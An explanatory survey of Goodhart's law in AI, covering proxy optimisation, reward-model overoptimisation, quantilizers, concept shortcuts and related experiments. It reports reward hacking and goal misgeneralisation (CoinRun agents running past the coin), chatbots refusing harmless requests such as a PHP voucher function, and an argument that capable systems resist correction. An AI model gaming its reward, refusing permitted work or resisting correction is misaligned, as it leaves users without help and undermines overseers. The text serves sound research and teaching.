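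Causal Goodhart occurs when an action changes the relationship between the proxy and the goal. If someone uses a wind map to place many windmills in one area, the windmills slow the wind there and the map is no longer accurate. A teacher who alters the marks raises the score without improving what students learn. A planner might learn to stay close behind lorries because they hide the lamp from the camera, even though the lamp is still red. In adversarial Goodhart, someone with different aims exploits the proxy. For example, people in colonial India are said to have bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones, though the story may be a legend. Similarly, a resident who wants less traffic could hang a red lantern at the end of the street so that cars mistake it for a red light.

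*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to an earlier version of the scheme, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be useful and that "regressional" does not seem to be what Goodhart had in mind. The second objection has some force, because ordinary noise makes high-scoring options worse than their scores suggest but does not make the score useless. Regressional error is also the easiest of the four types to correct, since an engineer who knows how noisy the readings are can discount the high ones. In the extremal case there are no data from which to calculate a discount, and *Embedded Agency* adds that the relationship between the score and the goal can change sharply and with little warning.

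### Light and heavy tails

Whether selection eventually stops helping depends on how the largest errors are distributed. Write

U = V + X

where U is the score, V the true value and X the error. Suppose that V and X are independent, that both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that a search has found a plan with a score of 10. The most likely explanation is an even split, V = 5 and X = 5. That is about 70 billion times as likely as V = 0 and X = 10, since a bell curve makes one deviation of 10 far rarer than two of 5. Half of the score is real on average, and a higher score still means a better plan.

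If the error instead has a heavy tail, so that the likelihood of a large error x falls only as 1/x³, the split V = 0 and X = 10 becomes more than 30,000 times as likely as the even one. A score of 10 then almost certainly comes from a large error on a mediocre plan. A detector that is usually excellent but wildly overconfident when the sun is behind the lamp is closer to this case, while one whose readings are all slightly noisy is closer to the first.

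*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved general versions of both cases. In the paper, a distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose the search keeps only plans that score above a threshold. If V and X are independent, V has no upper limit and the tail of X shrinks faster than any exponential, the average true value of the plans kept grows without limit as the threshold rises. If X has a sufficiently regular heavy tail, and the tail of V is sufficiently lighter, the average true value returns to what it was before any selection.

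The average returns to its starting level but cannot fall below it, because when the error is independent, a higher V always makes it easier to pass the threshold. The average rises under mild selection and comes back down under extreme selection, so a search that stops at the right point keeps a gain that a longer search would lose.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguished a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation does not help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. Which form applies again depends on the tail of the discrepancy. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the independence assumption and added a benign form, in which the goal has the heavier tail and optimisation stays useful.

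### A penalty for moving away from familiar behaviour

If errors are worst in unfamiliar territory, developers can penalise a system for going there. They commonly do so when they train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate the model's answers, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict the ratings, and the language model then trains for a high predicted rating minus a penalty. The penalty is proportional to the KL divergence, which is the average, over the new model's answers, of

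ln(new probability of the answer / old probability of the answer).

Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty can fail if the scores are heavy-tailed. Imagine that the old model's answers score above t with probability 1/t³. A new model behaves exactly like the old one, except that once in 100,000 answers it produces something with a score of a million. Its average score rises by about 10. An answer like that used to have a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, so the divergence is roughly

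10⁻⁵ × ln(10⁻⁵ / 10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 0.0003,

which is next to nothing. With scores a thousand times higher and a thousand times rarer, the average would rise by as much and the penalty would be smaller still. If the scores followed a bell curve with standard deviation 1, the same change would have a divergence of about five million, and no sensible training run would accept it.

The new model's average score is much higher, but its users get almost exactly the old model's answers, so they gain nothing. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. Their theorem shows that such models exist, but training may not produce one. They think training is more likely to move far from the old model and possibly improve the answers.

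Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two reward models. The scores that the larger model, Starling 7B-alpha, gave to 16,000 texts written by a chatbot were approximately bell-shaped. The results for texts made of random symbols were less clear. A search for high-scoring texts found one so improbable that using it 1 per cent of the time would add 13.35 units of divergence and raise the average score by about 0.02. These results are reassuring for those models, though light-tailed scores only suggest light-tailed errors. The theorems that guarantee good results also assume that error and value are independent, which Kwa and colleagues say seems to be false in practice.

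Putting an upper limit on a score removes the incentive to seek rare, enormous scores, but it does not prevent the other kind of failure. The planner with 10,000 plans still chose a bad one every time, even though its score had only two values, "approved" and "not approved".

### Attributes that the score leaves out

When errors are independent, extreme selection only wastes effort. It makes things worse than before when raising the score reduces something that people value but the score does not measure. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world in which several valuable attributes compete for limited resources and the system's score depends on only some of them.

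Their example is a service that recommends videos. It has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of the four, and limited attention means that the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The score counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose the service starts with 1 for each of these and 7 for each of the other two, that none can fall below zero, and that optimisation moves resources evenly from the second pair to the first. (The starting values are chosen here for illustration.)

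| | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The score rises throughout, while the true value rises to 20 and then falls below its starting level. Someone who saw only the first half would conclude that the score worked well.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if such a system settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were higher, the system could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the score. A second theorem gives the conditions under which the true value eventually falls below any given level, whichever attributes the designers put into the score. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable,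 and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

A learned concept can omit an attribute without anyone deciding to leave it out. If "clear road" does not depend on how close the car passes to cyclists, and closer passes save time, optimisation favours closer passes. The model assumes, though, that everything valuable competes for the same resources and that optimisation continues to the end. Optimisation puts no pressure on an omitted attribute that uses none of those resources, such as the colour of the car.

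Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found ways to avoid the loss. If the system leaves all omitted attributes unchanged, and designers build the score from the true values of the rest, each gain in the score is a real gain. This is hard to arrange when nobody has a complete list of the omitted attributes. Alternatively, people can replace the score at regular intervals, always counting the attributes that matter most at the time. This guarantees improvement until the attributes matter about equally, provided the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with the intervals. In the example, someone who could see all four numbers would change the score at the midway point. If the system might waste resources, the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to switch it off at once.

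### Why a low test error may not be low enough

A learned reward function can have a low test error and still lead to poor behaviour when a system optimises it. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) analyses this problem in terms of regret, which is how far the resulting behaviour falls short of the best possible behaviour under the true reward. If the expected test error is low enough, regret is low even in the worst case. But for any fixed test error above zero, there are realistic data distributions for which the error stays that low and the regret is large. The paper also proves that similar problems persist when developers penalise departures from a reference behaviour.

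The two results are compatible because "low enough" depends on the data. Suppose a detector is wrong on 0.1 per cent of a test set. Among scenes that make up a tenth of that set, it can then be wrong at most 1 per cent of the time. But among scenes that make up a thousandth of the set, it could be wrong every time. In general the error within a kind of scene can be as large as

average error / share of the data.

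A planner may seek out that kind of scene. Engineers could in principle calculate how accurate the detector has to be for a given set of roads, but they would need to know the rarest kind of scene the planner could exploit.

Even a small reward in the wrong place can determine what a system does if the system can collect it repeatedly. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the learned reward is a large amount M for reaching the real goal and M/20 per step for waiting in an intermediate state on the way. Reaching the goal commits the system to a long stay in an ordinary state. If that stay earns nothing and lasts much longer than twenty steps, waiting in the intermediate state forever has a higher average reward, so a system that optimises the learned reward perfectly will never go on to the goal.

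### Limiting the search or the concept

If the trouble comes from choosing the very top of a ranking, one can choose less greedily. Jessica Taylor (2016) proposed this in *Quantilizers*. A quantilizer starts from a baseline, such as the plans that a competent driver might produce, ranks them by score and picks at random from the top fraction q. No plan can then be more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the baseline. It follows that

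expected cost ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the baseline

for any cost that is never negative, wherever the errors happen to be. In the example with 10,000 plans, the baseline errs 0.1 per cent of the time. With q = 1 per cent the planner picks from the fastest 100 plans, ten of which are bad, and it errs 10 per cent of the time, which is exactly the limit. With q = 10 per cent it errs 1 per cent of the time but gives up more speed. With q = 0.1 per cent it picks from the ten bad plans only, and the guarantee is worthless.

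A quantilizer also prevents an exploit that the KL penalty does not. The answer with a score of a million became ten trillion times as likely as before, but it was still so rare that it barely raised the average divergence. A quantilizer with q = 1 per cent cannot make any answer more than 100 times as likely as before.

The guarantee requires a baseline that is already fairly safe, and it covers only one choice at a time. A car that makes 1,000 such choices with q = 1 per cent would make up to 100 bad ones on average, compared with one for the random baseline. The method doesn't determine q, so engineers have to choose it based on how much harm they will accept and an estimate of how often the baseline goes wrong.

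Another proposal is to change the concept rather than the search. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor et al., 2016) asks how to train conservative concepts, which include only things that closely resemble the positive examples. A conservative concept of a "safe plan" would exclude strange plans even if no rule forbids them. Likewise, a conservative concept of a smile would exclude the microscopic smiley faces because no training photograph looked like them. The drawback is that the system also rejects many harmless things that are unfamiliar.

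Suppose a conservative detector rejects eight of the ten bad plans and also 1,000 good ones. Two bad plans remain among 8,992, and a search for the fastest plan will still choose a bad one if those two are the fastest. Adding a quantilizer with q = 1 per cent reduces the risk of choosing a bad plan to about 2 per cent. But the system has to use learned features to measure how closely a plan resembles ordinary ones, and a plan that looks ordinary by those features may be strange in a way they don't capture.

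### The case for a general limit

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, go further and argue that general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimisation itself. Training never achieves its stated objective exactly, since the data are finite, the network can't represent every function and the procedure stops early. The objective also never captures everything the developers want, so the optimised score always differs from the goal. Nobody has the mathematical description of the goal needed to find out whether this discrepancy has a dangerous tail. Maier and colleagues conclude that the strong form of Goodhart's law is a plausible default and that the point where optimisation turns harmful can't be located in advance. They add that capable systems would tend to resist correction, because staying in operation helps with almost any goal, and that the result could be an irreversible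 loss of control. They suggest stopping training early or restricting the network's capacity.

The strongest part of the argument is the discrepancy, which hardly anyone would deny. The step from an unknown tail to a probably harmful one is weaker. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems cover only specific families of distributions, and the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed. Developers who can't calculate the turning point beforehand can still watch for it by comparing the score with fresh human judgments during training, which is roughly how experimenters have measured over-optimisation. These checks are less useful against the harms that most concern Maier and colleagues, which people either cannot see or see only once they are irreversible. Some critics, including the philosopher David Thorstad, whom Maier and colleagues cite, also doubt that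 AI systems will inevitably resist correction. Finally, Maier and colleagues give no figure for how much optimisation is too much, so a developer could accept their conclusion without knowing whether a current system is over the limit.

The mathematics also allows for systems that don't need a special limit. A weak search may never reach the bad cases. For example, a planner that compares ten plans makes a bad choice 1 per cent of the time, even if the bad plans are the fastest. Dragan made a similar point about the AI systems of 2024, which had learned imperfect goals but could not yet pursue them very well in new situations. This protection shrinks as systems improve. If errors are unrelated to the score, the protection lasts longer because a stronger search does not make them more common, but engineers have to show that the errors are unrelated. Restricting the options is the most dependable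 protection. If the car may choose only among twenty routes and approaches on which engineers have checked that the detector can detect every signal, even a perfect search cannot find a signal that it misses, unless someone has put up a temporary one since the check.

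## Experiments on which concepts training produces

Researchers can measure how well a learned concept matches its intended meaning if the test images have labels for that concept. BDD-OIA, a collection of about 23,000 dashcam frames from real streets, has labels for four actions (move forward, stop, turn left, turn right) and 21 yes/no concepts, such as a green light, a stop sign or an obstacle.

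Marconato and colleagues used these frames to test whether the shortcuts in their counting theorem occur in practice. Their model was again a concept extractor followed by a written rule. They varied what the model learned from, trained each version ten times, and scored actions and concepts by mean F1. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and penalizes both misses and false alarms. A detector that finds 40 of 100 red lights, and reports another 60 that aren't there, has an F1 of 40.

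| What the model learned from | Actions | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Action labels | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Action labels, with a penalty for neglecting some concept values | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Action labels and concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Concept labels only | 64.8 | 60.3 |

Concept supervision raised the concept score by 21 points and lowered the action score by about three. A developer who picked the version with the best action score would pass over both versions with good concepts. Across the ten runs trained on action labels alone, the standard deviation was 0.1 for action scores and 6.2 for concept scores, so models that did equally well on actions had learned noticeably different concepts.

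Marconato and colleagues used confusion matrices to show what kinds of errors the models made, which the averages don't reveal. Each matrix has a row for each true combination of concepts and a column for each combination the model predicted, so a perfect model fills only the diagonal. For some actions, the model trained on action labels put every row into a single column. Whatever was on the street, it predicted the same combination, from which the rule derived the correct action. With concept supervision, the entries moved much closer to the diagonal, except for left turns. In many frames, the annotators had marked the concepts needed for a left turn as absent, and the model learned to do the same.

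Shortcuts account for only part of the shortfall. The network trained on concept labels alone reached only 60.3, still about 40 points below a perfect score. Small objects, rare concepts and bad annotations could contribute. The theory also concerns models that predict labels perfectly, and an action score of 71.4 is far from perfect. The collapsed matrices are therefore better evidence of shortcuts than the score of 39.4.

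### Shortcuts under controlled conditions

Simpler tasks remove the doubt about whether the network can recognise its inputs. In one, Marconato and colleagues trained a network to compute the parity of three bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The network's input was the true bits, so it could have got every concept right by copying them. The training data included all eight combinations. For each of three system designs, the experimenters trained new models until 30 had near-perfect label scores. All of these models had learned a shortcut. When the task was to add two handwritten digits, again with every combination in the data, the share of such models that had learned a shortcut was between 83 and 100 per cent, depending on the design.

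The share fell to zero in both tasks when the experimenters made the network process each bit or digit separately. With three bits, this works if one small network reads each bit in turn, because only the correct reading fits the labels. The network could instead swap 0 and 1 or always give the same answer, but swapping all three bits changes the parity, and constant answers cannot produce both labels. A swap would go undetected with two bits, as in the exclusive-or example. It could also go undetected with three bits if each had its own network, because two of the networks could swap their readings without changing the parity.

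Separate processing also fails when the data have gaps. In the task MNIST-EvenOdd, the model again adds two handwritten digits, but training includes only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, half with two even digits and half with two odd ones. If the only pairs were 0 with 6 and 2 with 8, a model could get every sum right by reading both 0 and 6 as 3, and both 2 and 8 as 5. The trained models did something similar. One design scored 99.3 on the sums and 0.2 on the digits. Random guessing would have scored about 10 on the digits, so the models had systematically given digits the wrong names.

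Most remedies did little on their own. A penalty for failing to redraw the image left the digit score near zero in all three designs. Labels for every 4 and every 9 raised it to 21.5 in one design and had no effect in the other two. These weak results are surprising, because once a model reads 4 correctly, the known sums should also determine the reading of any digit paired with it. Combining these labels with a penalty for neglecting some digits raised the score to 88 and 98.6 in two designs, but only to 41.5 in the third. Adding a second task helped more. On three pairs of digits, models that learned only sums scored zero on the digits, while models that learned sums and products together scored at least 98.

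Training also seems to produce one variable rather than two when one is enough. In 2025, Bortolotti and colleagues studied models that learn the rule along with the concepts, and found that the learned rules were often much simpler than the true ones. Suppose a model has to decide whether the sum of two digits is odd. It doesn't need to recognise a 7, because it can sort the digits into even and odd and compare the results. If no training pair has an even digit before an odd one, the model can also learn a comparison that gives the wrong answer for such pairs. Remedies that work with a fixed rule often failed in these experiments.

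### Putting the car's concepts into an ambulance

Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) ran a version of the ambulance thought experiment from the theory. Their paper, *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, introduced rsbench, a set of test tasks that includes computer-generated street scenes with the same actions and concepts as BDD-OIA. The team trained five kinds of model on ordinary traffic rules, then tested them under a rule that lets the vehicle cross red lights in an emergency. The table gives mean F1 scores.

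| Model | Actions | Concepts | Actions under the ambulance rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog (probabilities and a written rule) | 80 | 49 | 62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks (degrees of truth and a written rule) | 82 | 46 | 72 |
| Concept bottleneck (some concept labels, learned rule) | 60 | 61 | 45 |
| Plain neural network | 93 | 44 | 47 |
| Network using CLIP, a model pre-trained on images and captions | 90 | 43 | 81 |

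All five models got worse. The theory predicts this for the two with a written rule. The last two have no written rule that engineers could replace, and Bortolotti and colleagues had to extract these models' concepts afterwards with a method that adds noise, so the figures for these two are harder to interpret.

A higher concept score did not reliably mean a smaller drop under the ambulance rule. The concept bottleneck had the best concepts but the worst result, partly because its simple learned rule already performed poorly in ordinary traffic. Logic Tensor Networks had slightly worse concepts than DeepProbLog but lost fewer points. The score averages about twenty concepts, so a confusion that has no effect under the new rule counts as much as one that sends the ambulance at a pedestrian. Engineers would need the score for each concept that the new rule uses.

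The suite also includes a program that counts the possible shortcuts before anyone trains a model. For the parity of three bits, with all eight combinations in the data, it found 24 maps from true to learned concepts that give perfect labels. With a single training example it found 192. The program works on every task in the suite except BDD-OIA, the only one with real street images, because that task doesn't meet the theory's assumptions.

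Later work has made the small tasks look much more tractable. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, labelled one image of each digit to serve as a prototype. The network places every image at a point in an abstract space and gives the highest probability to the concept whose prototype is nearest. Training then depends on how similar an image is to the labelled ones, as well as on whether the sum is correct. On MNIST-EvenOdd, this raised DeepProbLog's digit score from 4 to 96. A network that used the labelled images only for training beforehand, along with over 150 altered copies of them, scored 55.

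On BDD-OIA the same method, with 126 fully labelled frames, raised the concept score only from 8 to 16, and with standard deviations of 13 and 15, even this gain is uncertain. The model did collapse its concepts much less. The starting score of 8 is far below the 39.4 Marconato and colleagues reported on the same images, so the results are not directly comparable. The method also needs a nearly complete set of examples. In a task with coloured shapes, the concept score fell from 94 to 65 when one kind of shape or colour had no labelled example, and to 42 when two had none. Marconato and colleagues concluded in their overview that the most effective remedies require costly annotation, and that the field lacks benchmarks for highly challenging settings.

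None of these models drives a car, and in BDD-OIA a model predicts the safe actions from a single frame, so its mistakes never affect its next input. A vehicle has a sequence of frames, often a map and other sensors, and its developers may have labelled far more pedestrians and lamps than any of these experiments used. Such direct labels are the best-supported remedy, so the vehicle's concepts could be much better than 39.4. The designers of rsbench chose its tasks because they allow shortcuts, so high failure rates on them don't measure how common shortcuts are in driving software or how many crashes they cause. To find that out, researchers would need access to a vehicle's internal variables and independent labels for what was on the street.

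### An agent that ran past the coin

Systems without named concepts are harder to test, since there is no variable called "coin" to compare with real coins. Researchers can still change the scene and watch what the system does. The best-known case comes from CoinRun, a platform game with program-generated levels. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues described agents that were rewarded for reaching a coin, which always lay at the right-hand end of the level during training. The agents became good at reaching it, but when the experimenters moved the coin, they often ran past it to the end of the level.

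Reaching the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward on every training level, so inductive bias determined which goal the agents learned. Their skills carried over to the new levels, where they jumped over obstacles competently on the way to the wrong place. In 2023 Aligned AI, a company that Stuart Armstrong co-founded, announced that its version of concept extrapolation had fixed the error. No independent team appears to have published a replication.

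### Language models that answer the wrong kind of question

After its initial training on text, a chatbot learns many more behaviours and has to learn when each is appropriate. Developers teach these behaviours with separate collections of examples, perhaps one for writing code and another for refusing dangerous requests. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether models learn to use accidental features of these collections as cues for a behaviour. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. The model could do the sum, but something in the question had triggered the habit of contradicting the user.

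The team wrote an automatic search to find such cases. It starts from a long list of features a prompt might have, such as being in Russian or requiring a yes-or-no answer. A language model combines up to five of them into a prompt, the model under test answers, and another language model scores how inappropriate the answer is. Features that occur in high-scoring prompts become more likely in the next round, which typically has 360 new prompts. The team ran about fifteen searches in parallel for several rounds, then examined the top 75 results for each model and behaviour. The table gives the percentage that were clear failures.

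| Model | Needless code | Ignoring the user's distress or other needs | Wrongly contradicting the user | Refusing a harmless request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 12 | 52 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15 | 91 | 39 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32 | 39 | 9 | 1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 63 | 23 | 100 |
| Gemini 3 | 12 | 88 | 12 | 13 |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 4 | 60 | 13 | 100 |
| Tülu 3 (open model) | 47 | 100 | 85 | 97 |

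A score of 100 means that the search, after trying tens of thousands of prompts, could fill its list with harmless requests that the model refused. It does not measure how often the model fails in everyday use. The failures depended little on exact wording. When Murray and colleagues rephrased each of the top prompts 20 times and sampled 100 answers to every version, the models still failed in tens of per cent of cases on average for most behaviours, only slightly less often than with the original wording. A fifth behaviour, bringing in unwanted mathematics, was much rarer.

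One refusal suggests that a chatbot's category of dangerous requests can depend partly on alarming vocabulary. A user asked Sonnet 4.5 for a PHP function called "purchaseVoucher" that would work like an existing one called "getInvoiceList". The model refused, calling the request extremely dangerous and probably illegal, and pointed to the financial terms. The training data of commercial models are secret, so nobody outside the companies can trace the cause.

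Tülu 3's developers have published its training data, so Murray and colleagues could test what caused one of its errors. About 250 examples taught the model to reject false claims about inventions, such as a question about when James Watt invented the aeroplane. The model then also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. In the examples, questions of this form had always contained a false claim. The team trained new versions with different mixtures of data. Either removing some of the rejections or adding true claims with correct answers made the model deny true inventions less often, and it still rejected over 90 per cent of the false ones. This experiment shows that the examples caused the error, and that the error was easy to correct once its cause was known.

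Other triggers had nothing to do with meaning. The word "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in Tülu 3's training data, 85 per cent of them in one collection of coding problems, and the model sometimes answers formally worded questions with code. Rewriting 1,500 logic questions in the style of a data-extraction exercise made Tülu 3's answers 70 per cent shorter and reduced its accuracy by 14 per cent. The same change hardly affected Qwen2-7B, which had different training data.

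The study covers single questions rather than conversations, and its data experiments left out the full reinforcement learning that usually follows. Preliminary evidence from the team suggests that this later stage can weaken or strengthen such habits. A more fundamental limitation is that the tests measured behaviour, not internal categories. Haiku 4.5 presumably had a good representation of the sum but the wrong boundary for when to contradict someone. A user sees the same result as if the representation were wrong, but the fault may be easier to repair if the network already has the right concept.

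### Do networks arrive at the same concepts?

There is evidence that networks will often learn categories like ours. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks represent the world more similarly as they grow more capable, even if one learns from images and another from text. If the structure of the world leads learners to one set of categories, that set might well include ours, and most of the strange maps in the counting theorem would never occur.

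The evidence comes from comparing how networks arrange the same items. One test uses 1,024 pictures with captions. For each picture, researchers find the ten others that a vision network places nearest to it and the ten captions that a language model places nearest to the picture's own caption, then count how many of those captions belong to the ten pictures. If the two arrangements were unrelated, about 1 per cent would match (10/1,023). Other measures compare the whole arrangement, including distances between items that are far apart.

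Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger networks can look more alike for reasons unrelated to the world. Measures that compare how two networks arrange a whole set of items give positive scores even to random numbers, and the scores rise with the number of values a network uses for each item. Researchers also tend to report the best match between any two layers, and deeper networks offer more pairs to choose from. The team corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions many times and keeping only the similarity that exceeded the shuffled scores.

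Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. For one common measure of the whole arrangement, the correlation between similarity and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while for the nearest-neighbour measure it stayed near 0.85. They conclude that capable networks increasingly agree on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart items are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also finds agreement in structure rather than in geometry, even with a measure of distance that follows the local shape of the data.

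Nearly all capable networks agree about which images are neighbours. This is evidence against the more bizarre possibilities, such as maps that classify the same pedestrian differently depending on the light, because those maps would have to separate images that the networks place together. The success of prototypes on digits is further evidence, since one labelled image per digit can only be enough if the network groups digits roughly as people do.

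Two networks can have the same neighbours for each input and still draw category boundaries in different places. Both may place a lamp bleached by low sun between the clearly red lamps and the unlit ones, yet only one may classify it as a red light. Shared neighbours are also compatible with a variable that fires for both red lights and pedestrians, because such a variable covers two neighbourhoods. Gröger and colleagues compared networks with each other, not with people, so the networks could share a grouping that no engineer intended.

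*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that there is also no consensus about what the networks are converging on, and that the link between similarity and performance holds only when similarity is measured by the overlap of neighbours. A planner needs a model that predicts the effects of actions, and *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes the question as largely unexplored for such models.

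A network may also rely on a useful category missing from the engineers' list. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) studied cases where such a category disrupts the expected relation between two listed ones. In news headlines, for example, positive and negative sentiment tend to exclude each other, but both increase with the intensity of feeling. A model limited to the first two concepts cannot consistently represent intensity. Formally, three concepts are frustrated if the sign of the relation between the two listed ones differs from the product of the signs of their relations to the unlisted one. Here the first sign is negative and the product is positive.

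In 600 artificial data sets, models restricted to the listed concepts were less accurate when an unlisted concept conflicted with them in this way, and identified the listed concepts less accurately too. Unrestricted networks did equally well whether the unlisted concept conflicted with the listed ones or reinforced them. Parisini and colleagues then tried two real tasks, detecting sarcasm in 28,000 headlines and telling gulls from terns in photographs. Adding the missing concept to the training labels reduced the measured frustration in both tasks.

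The evidence from the real tasks is weak. Both results have a p-value of 0.0488, just below the usual threshold of 0.05, and the team had picked sets of three concepts that it already knew to be frustrated. The method also measures conflict with whichever unlisted feature conflicts most, and its theory assumes simple linear relations. The results don't contradict the findings on shared neighbours, since many networks could learn the same concept of intensity of feeling even though the engineers' list omits it. For a car, the missing concept might be "the driver ahead has seen the pedestrian", which would help predict when to brake but is not among the 21 concepts of BDD-OIA.

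## Experiments on optimising against a learned concept

A search for high scores can find large errors that an ordinary test would miss. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) took a network that misread about one handwritten digit in a hundred and searched for images that it would classify with high confidence. They found patterns of grey static that the network classified as digits with 99.99 per cent confidence.

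### Images optimised for a class score

The search imitates evolution. It starts with random noise and stores the best image so far for each class. At each step it picks a stored image, changes parts of it at random and runs the result through the network, which returns a score for every class. If the new image scores higher than the stored one for any class, it replaces that stored image. The search is guided only by these scores and has no photographs or digits to copy.

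With digits, fewer than 50 rounds of this search were enough to fool the network. A second network, which had learned 1,000 classes from 1.3 million photographs, was harder to fool. When the search altered individual pixels, the median confidence after 20,000 rounds was only 21.6 per cent, although confidence reached at least 99 per cent for 45 classes. Nguyen and colleagues then let the search alter a formula that computes each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce stripes, symmetry and repetition. After 5,000 rounds the median was 88.1 per cent, about as high as for real photographs.

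Most of these images are unrecognisable, but they are not arbitrary. The "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" has red stitching on white. Many repeat one pattern, and removing some of the copies often lowered the network's confidence slightly. To do well in training, the network needed only features that distinguish a baseball from the other 999 classes, and an image can contain more of those features than any baseball does. Similarly, the image that scores highest as a "red light" might be a sheet of red discs.

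Nguyen and colleagues attribute the high confidence to how such a network divides the space of all possible images into regions, one for each class. Real photographs fill only a small part of each region, and an image deep inside a region gets a high score even if it resembles nothing in the training data. Yudkowsky's microscopic smiley faces would be such images.

Different networks share some of the errors. When the search produced images for one of two differently built networks, the other assigned the same top label to between 17 and 21 per cent of them, compared with about 0.1 per cent expected by chance. An attacker can therefore sometimes prepare an image on one network and use it against another.

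These networks are old, and the search could produce any array of pixels, most of which a street camera will never record. A language model's outputs in training are less restricted than the images a street camera can record, because the model can write any text.

### A large model in place of people

Measuring how optimisation affects a reward model (the network that predicts people's ratings of a chatbot's answers) requires the true ratings of a great many answers, and collecting these from people is too expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on most of these labels. Finally, they optimised for a proxy's score and recorded the gold model's scores for the results.

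The simplest method is best-of-n: generate n answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score. The KL divergence from the original model's behaviour is then

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

With d for its square root, the average gold score, measured from the starting point, closely follows

R(d) = d(a − bd).

The constant a is the initial gain in score per unit of d, and b determines how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. The slope of the curve is a − 2bd, so the score peaks at d = a/(2b), where it equals a²/(4b). Gao and colleagues give a and b only in graphs, so the following example uses invented values, a = 1 and b = 0.25.

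| Answers compared (n) | Distance (d) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The best of 60,000 answers is then about as good as the best of four or five, even though its proxy score is far higher. Gao and colleagues chose the formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it later predicted the results up to 60,000. That makes it much more convincing than a formula fitted after all the data had been collected.

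The reinforcement learning results fit R(d) = d(a − b ln d), with different constants and a peak at d = e^(a/b − 1). Reinforcement learning moves the model much further for the same gain, so developers can infer little about a safe distance for one method from a safe distance for the other. Larger proxies had a smaller b with both methods. Optimised models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached the peak at almost the same distance. However, this compares only two sizes, and Gao and colleagues warn that the pattern may not hold once models are capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

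Independent, bell-shaped noise in the proxy's scores would not cause the decline, so Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For instance, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length long after it has stopped helping.

One of their test questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The proxy's top-scoring answer was "A sponge" out of ten answers, a tornado out of 100, and a pothole out of 30,000. The gold model scored the tornado well below the sponge but the pothole slightly above it (0.55 against 0.48). Most people would surely prefer the sponge, so the gold model is also a proxy, and the experiment cannot detect errors that both models share. Gao and colleagues consider this their main limitation.

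### Later tests of the curve

The rise and fall also appears with other kinds of proxy. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions. A cheap language model checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward was the share of criteria met. Every 20 steps, a stronger model from another company graded answers to separate test questions. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's score for the same answers climbed to 72 per cent. On scientific questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5 to about 46 per cent.

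A stricter judge would give lower scores throughout, but strictness alone cannot explain why one score falls while the other rises. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy equal to the true score plus a constant ranks every answer correctly, so best-of-n does no harm however large n is. Whether a proxy's errors produce a peak depends on which options they favour, as with the planner's ten bad plans.

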